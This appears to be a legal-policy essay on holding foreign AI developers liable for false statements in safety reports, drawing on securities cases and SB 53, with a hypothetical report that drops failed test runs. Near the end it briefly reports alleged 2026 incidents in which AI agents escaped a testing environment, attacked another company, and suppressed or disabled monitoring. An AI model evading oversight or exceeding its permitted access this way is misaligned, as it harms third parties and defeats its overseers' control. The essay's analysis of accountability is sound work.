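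The Alberta Securities Commission also investigated. In June 2017 its spokeswoman told Hart Energy, an industry news service, that it had reached "a different conclusion to that of the SEC", and it had brought no charges. The SEC thanked the Alberta commission for its help when announcing its own case, so the two regulators were apparently able to cooperate on the evidence even though they reached different conclusions.

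Supporters of retained liability can cite this case, because without American liability no regulator would have penalized the company. Critics can answer that the SEC overrode the judgement of the home authority, which knew the company and the rules best. But Penn West had conceded that its old accounting was "not supportable" and had corrected its accounts, so the SEC was not punishing a practice that was lawful in Canada.

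Investors sued in both countries. Penn West's shares had fallen 15% on the first trading day after it announced the problem, according to BLB&G's *In re Penn West Petroleum Ltd. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' American law firm. The American settlement covered purchases on a US market, as *Morrison* requires, and a separate Canadian settlement covered purchases in Canada. Penn West's insurers paid C$53 million, with C$26.5 million going to each class before costs (CNW's *$53M Settlement of the Penn West Petroleum Ltd. Canadian Securities Class Actions* (2016)).

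### Research In Motion

Research In Motion (RIM), the Ontario maker of the BlackBerry phone, used Form 40-F for its annual reports and Form F-10 for share offerings. It paid many employees partly in stock options, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. RIM told investors that it set this price at the market value on the day it granted the options. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2009), executives instead backdated the option documents to days when the shares had been cheaper. The company did this for about 1,400 grants between 1998 and 2006.

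In May 2000, for example, RIM offered a prospective manager 100,000 options at C$53.50 a share. The share price fell before he started work, so executives allegedly gave him an earlier date and a price of C$35.45. That reduced what he would have to pay for the shares by:

(C$53.50 − C$35.45) × 100,000 = C$1.805 million

Under accounting rules, this kind of benefit counted as pay, but RIM left it out of its expenses. In 2007, RIM corrected its accounts by adding $248 million in charges for fiscal years 1999 to 2006.

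The SEC brought its case under sections 10(b) and 17(a) and the rules on reports and record-keeping. It accused the two co-chief executives only of violating the parts of section 17(a) that don't require intent. RIM and four executives settled in February 2009 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2009). The company accepted a court order against further violations and paid no penalty, partly because it had cooperated. The executives each paid a penalty of between $150,000 and $500,000, for a total of $1.425 million.

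The Ontario Securities Commission had settled its own case twelve days earlier. That settlement covered RIM, the same four executives and some other directors, and included payments of C$76.85 million. Here the home regulator obtained far more money than the host did. The backdating also broke a Toronto Stock Exchange rule, so Ontario had its own reasons to act.

These cases show that the SEC can penalize false statements in MJDS filings, but neither tested whether it could discover a lie across the border. RIM told the SEC about its internal review on the day it announced the review, and Penn West reported its own accounting problem. Both companies settled before a trial, and both had shares on American exchanges, which gave them a reason to cooperate. A company that hid its records and no longer needed American investors would be much harder to pursue.

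The Penn West case was also slow. The company paid its penalty more than three and a half years after it filed the false report, and the SEC settled with the last executives after six years. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that period, so a host regulator needs some power to act before a case ends, such as by suspending acceptance of the developer's reports.

### Paying twice for one falsehood

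American constitutional law does little to stop two countries from punishing the same false statement. The ban on double jeopardy does not cover ordinary civil penalties, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that separate governments may each punish the same act even in criminal cases. To avoid being punished twice, a company therefore depends mainly on the regulators' willingness to coordinate.

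In the RIM case, the SEC ordered the executives to give up about $843,000 they had gained from backdated options, plus interest, but counted money they had already repaid to RIM as satisfying that order. They still had to pay the penalties. Under a written policy in place since 2018, Justice Department lawyers should consider what a company has paid to other authorities, including foreign ones, for the same misconduct. In private suits, limiting each class to one country's markets keeps an investor from collecting twice for the same share.

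Two penalties for one statement aren't necessarily unfair. The mining company deceived buyers in both countries, and a Canadian fine that reflects only Canadian losses leaves the American ones uncounted. The case for a deduction is stronger when each authority bases its penalty on the whole company. If ten countries copied the European cap of 3% of worldwide turnover, and a developer with revenue of $20 billion made the same false statement to all of them, the combined maximum would be:

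10 × 3% × $20 billion = $6 billion

An AI law could require the host regulator to work out its own penalty and then subtract what the developer has actually paid abroad for the same statement. If the host regulator would have fined the developer $60 million, and the home authority has collected $10 million, the developer owes the host $50 million. Arranging a cheap settlement at home first wouldn't protect the developer. The law shouldn't subtract foreign fines from compensation the developer owes to injured people, because those people receive nothing from the fines.

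The law also shouldn't stop the host from acting merely because the home authority investigated and brought no case. A rule that did so would have blocked the SEC's action against Penn West. The home authority's reasons for not bringing a case can still count as evidence that the developer had reasonable grounds for the statement.

### Agents and representatives for AI developers

The closest AI counterpart to Form F-X is Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which requires a developer outside the Union to appoint an *authorised representative* inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

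The representative does much more than an American agent. It must check that the developer has prepared the model's technical documentation and met its main duties under the Act. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the European market. It must hand over information when the AI Office gives a reason for asking, and officials can contact the representative instead of the developer. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

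The duty to resign could give the AI Office an early warning, but the developer chooses and pays the representative and may decide how much the representative learns. A representative with only the finished documents can't tell whether the developer left out a failed test. A host that wants the evidence within reach should also require the developer to keep the underlying test records, or a protected copy, with its representative. The drawback is that dangerous information would then be stored in an additional place.

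New York's duty to register is weaker. The statement of ownership and contacts gives officials someone to call, but it doesn't commit the developer to accept legal papers or produce records. New York could add that commitment when it next amends the law, and it would take little extra work because the developer already files the statement.

A state could also ask a foreign developer to consent to being sued in its courts. The Supreme Court held in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) that the Constitution's due process clause did not prevent Pennsylvania from treating a company's registration to do business as consent to lawsuits there, even over events elsewhere. An AI law can require a narrower consent that, like Form F-X, covers only disputes about what the developer filed. This would be easier to defend in court and less alarming to developers.

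### Sharing evidence between AI authorities

No published agreement appears to give AI regulators in different countries what the 1988 memorandum gave the SEC. The British and American governments agreed in 2024 that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing models and share information about risks. This cooperation could help a regulator understand a test, but neither institute enforces a ban on false statements, and the agreement wasn't written to help regulators collect evidence for a penalty.

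Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union with which it has an adequate confidentiality arrangement. An American regulator could try to negotiate such an arrangement before it accepts European reports. It would have the most leverage then, because developers and the Commission would both want it to accept the reports.

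It is less clear that California or New York could sign such an arrangement. The Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, though states have signed many informal ones. The 1988 memorandum is encouraging because its Canadian parties were provincial bodies and it was a statement of intent, not a treaty. A state attorney general could probably do something similar, but the Commission might reasonably doubt whether the state could keep a foreign report secret.

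An AI agreement could copy most of the memorandum. The duty to share suspicions without being asked matters most, because a developer's reports to different authorities may contradict each other and each authority sees only the reports it receives. The agreement should also allow requests about conduct that is lawful in the home country. It would need one new term, on access to the model itself, because securities investigators work mainly with documents and witnesses, while an AI authority may need its foreign counterpart to rerun a test on a particular version of a model and share the result.

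Until such agreements exist, a host has to get its evidence from the developer. It can make that a condition of accepting the report:

> A developer that files an accepted report must appoint an agent in this State to receive legal papers about the report, and keep one until six years after it stops offering the model here. On request, it must produce in this State the records behind the report, wherever it keeps them. If it does not, the Office may refuse its later reports and may ask a court to suspend its offering of the model here.

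Some countries restrict companies from handing evidence directly to foreign authorities, so a developer there might be unable to keep a promise to provide evidence. The host would then have to either reach an agreement with that country's government or decline the developer's reports.

### A developer with nothing to seize

Suppose a foreign developer has no office, staff or bank account in the host country. The host accepts the developer's report, later proves that it was false, and fines the developer $100 million. If the developer ignores the fine, its home courts will probably refuse to collect it, for the same reason that Canadian courts hesitate to enforce American penalties.

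The host's best leverage is access to its market. If the developer sells access to a model on its own servers, the host can order it to stop serving local customers and require local cloud companies and app stores to stop distributing the model. It may also be able to seize payments that local customers still owe. These measures work best against a developer that earns a lot in the country. They also harm customers who did nothing wrong, and a small host that blocks a popular model may lose more than the developer does.

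The host could also require a developer without local assets to provide a bank guarantee, from which the regulator would collect if a court imposed a fine. If a bank charged 2% a year for a $20 million guarantee, the developer would pay $400,000 annually. That is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could keep a start-up out, so the host might reduce the guarantee for small developers or accept insurance instead.

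Neither measure does much about a model that people have already downloaded, and its developer may earn nothing in the host country that officials could withhold. The host could penalize executives who travel there or local companies that knowingly rely on the false report, but those are weak substitutes. A host that accepts a foreign report on a downloadable model from a developer it can't reach is in practice trusting the developer and its home authority, whatever the host's own law provides about false statements.

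## Testing five statements in a foreign AI safety report

Suppose a European developer is well within California's reach. It has an office in San Francisco, sells access to its models from its own servers, and earns enough to be a large frontier developer under SB 53. On 1 March 2027 it releases a new model and files with California's Office of Emergency Services the report on that model that it wrote for the EU's AI Office. California has no rule that accepts such reports, so this example needs an invented one:

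> A developer meets the content requirements of section 22757.12(c) by filing a complete copy of the model report it gave the AI Office. A report is not misleading merely because it omits a subject listed in that section. Section 22757.12(e) still applies to every statement in the report about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer must keep each tested version of the model for three years and, on request, give the attorney general the records behind any statement.

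Section 22757.12(e), SB 53's ban on false statements, has a good-faith exception. We assume that the developer has to prove the exception applies. In October an employee complains, and the attorney general demands the records behind five statements.

| Kind of statement | What the developer wrote | What the attorney general finds |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "We ran our biological-risk test on the released model." | The developer tested a version from January, then trained the model for six more weeks |
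| Measured result | "Our safeguards blocked 98% of attempts to obtain dangerous biological advice." | It left out 100 of its 500 attempts, which it had labelled "failed runs" |
| Judgment | "We believe the model is below our danger threshold for biological weapons." | An outside laboratory had told it that the model helped novices considerably |
| Forecast | "We expect these safeguards to prevent serious misuse for at least a year." | A researcher got around them in July |
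| Promise | "We will pause sales of the model if it crosses the threshold." | A test in September put the model over the threshold, and sales continued |

### A test on the wrong version

The attorney general can prove the statement about the biological-risk test false without knowing any biology. Developers give each saved version of a model an identifying code. If the code in the test log differs from the code of the model on sale, the developer did not test that model.

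She also has to show that the error was material. If the developer had spent the six weeks correcting the way the model writes dates, no official judging its dangers would care. Here the developer trained it on scientific papers, so the January result is a poor guide to what the released model knows. She could rerun the test on both versions, which is why the rule makes the developer keep them. But she shouldn't have to prove that the later version was more dangerous, because an official deciding how far to trust the result would want to know that it came from a different version.

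The employee who wrote the report believed that her colleagues had repeated the test in February because the schedule called for it. She was honest, but she could have checked the log in a few minutes, so her statement was probably not reasonable and the exception would not apply. The developer probably violated SB 53 and would face a modest penalty, since the law ties the amount to severity. The exception would protect the developer if a software fault had put the wrong code in the log and an ordinary check would not have revealed it.

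### A score without the failed runs

The developer's safeguards consist of a filter and the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. In 100 of the 500 attempts the filter timed out, and the engineers dropped those runs from the results. The safeguards blocked 392 of the remaining 400:

392 ÷ 400 = 98%

In the dropped runs, the model refused 40 times and gave the dangerous advice 60 times. Over all 500 attempts, the safeguards therefore blocked:

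(392 + 40) ÷ 500 = 86.4%

The advice got through 13.6% of the time, nearly seven times the 2% that the report implied.

The developer can reply that 98% is correct for the runs it counted. But it wrote "attempts" without saying that it had discarded a fifth of them, so the statement is at best a half-truth. To prove this, the attorney general needs the raw logs of all 500 attempts and any rule for excluding runs that the engineers wrote before they saw the results. Such a rule would suggest honesty, whereas one that first appears after the engineers had read the 60 dangerous answers would suggest dishonesty.

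A developer can often legitimately leave out test runs. If a power cut stops a test before the model receives the question, the run provides no information about the safeguards. A timeout is different if customers' requests pass through the same filter, because an attacker could get the same timeout. Engineers who never considered this may have acted in good faith, but a court would probably find the 98% figure unreasonable. The developer would likely lose unless it proved that only the test equipment caused the timeouts. It could have avoided the dispute by adding "excluding 100 attempts in which the filter timed out".

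### A judgment about the threshold

The stated belief that the model is below the threshold is harder to challenge, because a sincere belief can be wrong. The leading U.S. case on such statements is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which ran pharmacy services for nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued under section 11, without alleging that Omnicare had doubted its own statement.

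The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It also held that a company can be liable for an opinion in three situations, which would look like this in the developer's case:

- **The company doesn't hold the opinion.** The developer's head of safety wrote to a colleague in February that the model was "clearly over the line".
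- **The opinion contains a false fact.** The developer wrote that it believed the model was below the threshold "because two laboratories found no meaningful help", when only one laboratory had tested it.
- **The company leaves out facts about the basis of its opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would infer.** The Court's example was a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

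The outside laboratory's finding resembles the lawyers' contrary advice. In February the laboratory reported that novices using the model completed twice as many steps in a planning exercise as novices using a search engine. An official who read that the developer believed its model was below the threshold would assume that the developer's evidence broadly supported that belief.

A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way. The Court gave the example of a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. The developer probably wouldn't have to disclose the doubts of one biologist on its staff of seven either. Courts also have to read an opinion together with the warnings around it and the customs of the industry, and a precise opinion implies more investigation than a loose one. If the developer had written that the model raised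 a novice's chance of success by less than 2%, readers would expect it to have measured the increase.

Justice Scalia thought the majority had gone too far on omitted facts. He argued that someone who relies on an expert's opinion also relies on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. That argument would appeal to AI developers, since nobody has settled how much testing a threshold judgment needs. But Scalia accepted that readers may presume expertise on subjects a company must cover, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The majority's test also fits the developer's case better, because an official can't judge a laboratory finding she hasn't been told about.

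A footnote in *Omnicare* suits AI less well. The Court wrote that a company is not liable for stating an opinion it didn't believe if the opinion turned out to be correct, since such a statement is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose a developer believed its model was over the threshold, reported that it was under, and the model did turn out to be under. A safety regulator has good reason to punish the developer, because a similar report about its next model may be false. A drafter who agrees should expressly ban developers from stating beliefs they do not hold.

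*Omnicare* interprets a federal securities statute. A California court need not apply it to SB 53, which is worded differently and has an exception that section 11 lacks. But the Supreme Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation, so a state judge might still find its reasoning persuasive.

To decide this point under either law, the attorney general needs the laboratory's report and a record of how the developer reached its judgment. If the developer's scientists discussed the finding and concluded that the exercise was too easy to reveal much about real laboratory work, the judgment may have been reasonable, although the developer would still have to justify leaving the finding out. If nobody discussed it, the developer will probably lose. The outcome could depend on the minutes of one meeting and is much harder to predict than the outcomes for the test and the score.

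### A forecast that failed after four months

The researcher's success in July doesn't prove that the forecast was false in March. The attorney general has to find out what the developer knew when it filed the report by examining its tests of the safeguards, its list of known weaknesses and its staff's estimates. The good-faith exception would protect the forecast if the developer had paid skilled attackers to try the safeguards for six weeks and fixed every weakness they found, and the researcher used a method that nobody had described before. The exception would not protect the forecast if a February memo had predicted that the safeguards would last "a couple of months".

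Companies that sell securities have a special protection for forecasts, which Congress enacted in 1995. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that the law aims to encourage companies to publish projections "without fear of open-ended liability". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company is not liable to investors for a forward-looking statement if it meets any one of these conditions:

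- it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about important factors that could make the results differ;
- the statement was immaterial;
- the investors fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

These are alternatives. Read literally, they protect a company that attaches good warnings even if its chief executive knew the forecast was false. They also protect a company that attaches no warnings if its executives were only careless, or if only junior staff knew the forecast was false.

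The safe harbour covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so it may not cover forecasts in a Canadian company's first American prospectus. It also excludes initial public offerings, takeover bids and statements in financial accounts prepared under generally accepted accounting principles. If a court orders a company not to commit further violations of the antifraud provisions, the company loses the safe harbour for statements about its business for three years, unless the SEC decides otherwise. Penn West may have lost it after its 2017 settlement. The Securities Act contains a parallel provision, the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*.

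For an AI law, the most important limit of the safe harbour in § 78u–5 is that it applies only to private lawsuits, not to SEC actions. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, so an exact copy of the safe harbour would give developers no protection. Extending it to public enforcement would create a serious gap, because a developer could publish a forecast it knew to be false as long as it added suitable warnings. SB 53's existing exception is better for safety reports because it protects a developer whose safeguards fail despite a careful forecast, but not one that knew its forecast was false or never tested the safeguards.

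The warnings could still help the developer show that its forecast was reasonable. A warning that outside testers had found a new way around the safeguards about once every five weeks would help an official judge how far to trust the forecast, while a remark that "AI is unpredictable" would not. Given that rate, the developer might also decide to forecast less than a year ahead. A warning can itself mislead, for example if the developer writes that someone "might" get around the safeguards when someone already has.

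Canadian courts have considered whether a forecast implies that its author had reasonable grounds. In *Kerr v. Danier Leather* (2007), the trial judge held that a forecast in a prospectus did imply this, but the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Mondaq, the Supreme Court of Canada found an implied claim of reasonableness in Danier's wording but did not decide whether every forecast contains one. A host can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the developer to state the grounds for each forecast, which would give the attorney general a factual statement to check.

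### A promise to pause

The developer broke its promise when it failed to pause in September, but that does not prove the promise was false in March. A promise describes what the developer intends at the time. To prove it false, the attorney general has to show that in March the developer did not intend to pause, or that it made the promise misleading by leaving out facts.

Emails in which executives agreed to keep selling regardless of the test results would settle the question. Suppose she finds none, but learns that nobody at the company had authority to order a pause, and that in January it had signed contracts guaranteeing large customers two years of uninterrupted service. The developer may have meant its promise but given it little thought. An official would still have taken the promise to mean that a pause was practical, so the contracts support a charge of misleading by omission.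 Good faith alone would not be enough, because the developer would also have to show that making the promise was reasonable with those contracts in force, and a court could rule either way.

The attorney general has an easier case if the developer put the same promise in its frontier AI framework, because good faith doesn't excuse a breach of the framework. That case would require only the wording of the promise, the September test result and proof that sales continued.

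However, under the text in AGORA's archive, a developer may make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer could therefore have dropped the promise in August, published the change in September and continued selling lawfully. The public might rely on the abandoned promise for up to a month. A host that wants to rely on promises should require notice before a developer withdraws one. It should also treat promises in an accepted foreign report as part of the framework. Otherwise, a developer could make its boldest commitments only in the foreign report, where they would bind it least. These rules might, however, lead developers to promise less.

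### Falsity without accounting standards

Critics can argue that this kind of liability works in securities law because accountants agree on how to measure a company's finances. Penn West's reported operating costs were false because they broke accounting rules. AI developers have no comparable rules for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons or for deciding how many attempts make a fair test. If two qualified laboratories can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, a court has no obvious basis for calling one of them false. The California legislature found in SB 53 that the public needs "standardized" and "objective" reporting from developers, but the law prescribes no tests.

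The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on whether the model could work alone for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the ability was absent, and that an earlier, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. A court asked to decide whether the model had "long-range autonomy" would first have to choose a definition.

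This objection is strong for judgments but weak for statements about what a developer did. The attorney general does not need a measurement standard to decide whether a developer tested the January version or the March one, or whether it discarded 100 runs, because she can compare the report with the developer's own records. She can also answer some questions about the threshold judgment without such a standard, including whether the developer believed it and whether the developer hid the laboratory's finding. *Omnicare* concerned an opinion about whether contracts were lawful, a subject on which qualified lawyers often disagree.

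Standards are more necessary for comparing companies, which is why the SEC wanted Canadian earnings restated under US accounting rules. If two developers truthfully report scores of 98% and 86% on different tests, readers can't tell from the scores whose model is safer, and liability for false statements doesn't help because both scores are true.

Real model reports contain both kinds of claim. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI judged the model below its "High" cybersecurity threshold and predicted that models would cross it soon. The prediction seems to have come true with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as High. But the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. If the developer could not tell, outsiders with less access would find it hard to prove that the earlier judgment or the prediction was wrong.

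Outsiders can more easily check claims about how a product works. A longer version of the GPT-5.3-Codex report states that users can choose which websites the model may visit for each project. A customer could test this in a few minutes by blocking a site and asking the model to open it. OpenAI's statement that the model "completed our full testing and governance process" is also factual, but an outsider would need the company's internal records to check it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models, which is also hard to establish from outside.

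A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 may test claims of this sort. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the case reaches trial, monitoring logs and staff testimony could show how closely OpenAI was watching its agents, even without an agreed measure of danger.

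The allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may reveal little about how courts will interpret section 22757.12(e). The attorney general's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, even though the office had served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Disputes like this are a reason to make producing records a condition of accepting a report.

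Until standards exist, a host can require each developer to state which version of the model it tested, which tools the model could use, how many attempts it made and what it counted as a success. This description of the method then serves as the standard for that report. If the developer writes that it counted every attempt but its logs contain attempts it left out, the statement is false regardless of how other laboratories count.

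### Whether liability makes reports vaguer

The 98% figure and the claim about the released model created the clearest violations because they were specific. For the next model, the developer's lawyers could replace them with "we conducted extensive testing and consider the safeguards robust", which is much harder to prove false but much less useful.

Omnicare raised this objection in the Supreme Court, arguing that companies would stop publishing opinions. The Court disagreed, reasoning that companies have a strong incentive to keep giving investors information because they want to sell their shares. It said they can avoid liability by disclosing the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. It added that discouraging misleading opinions would be "all to the good".

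The Court's reasoning is less reassuring for safety reports because the commercial pressure to disclose is probably weaker than in a share sale. Some business customers ask about safety, but a developer's customers mainly want to know what a model can do for them, and a detailed account of its dangers may put them off. Hedging is a concern even in securities law. Scalia mockingly wondered whether companies would have to write "in my highly tentative estimation", and the Mondaq article predicted that *Omnicare* would bring a rapid increase in hedges and disclaimers.

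Candid developers may also give prosecutors material to use against themselves. In its suit against OpenAI, California cites the company's October disclosure that agents used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. A host can reduce this risk by lowering the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own errors, and by requiring all developers to disclose such incidents so that the candid ones aren't at a disadvantage.

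Requiring specific content is the most direct answer to vague writing. If the law requires the number of attempts, a developer that writes "extensive testing" has broken the content rule, and the attorney general doesn't need to prove that anyone was misled. SB 53 is weak here because it asks large developers only for "summaries" of their assessments and results. The invented acceptance rule is weaker still, since it leaves the level of detail to Europe. California could fix this with a one-page form attached to the European report, on which the developer would state:

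- the identifying codes of the tested and released versions, and any training between them;
- the number of attempts in each test, how many it excluded and why;
- the strongest evidence against its judgment that the model is below the threshold;
- the grounds for each forecast about its safeguards;
- who has authority to pause sales or training, and any contract that would make a pause difficult.

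The number of excluded runs alone would have told officials a good deal. If they knew that the developer had left out 100 attempts, they could work out the lowest and highest possible results without seeing its logs:

392 ÷ 500 = 78.4%

(392 + 100) ÷ 500 = 98.4%

That range is wide enough to prompt a question about the missing runs before anyone has to allege a lie.

The form also has drawbacks. Developers may concentrate on the items it lists and neglect other dangers, and officials would have to revise it as testing methods change. Some answers could help an attacker, so the developer would have to file them confidentially. But a careful developer should be able to fill in the page from existing records in a few hours, and if a developer can't identify the version it tested, that is a more serious problem than the work of filling in the form.
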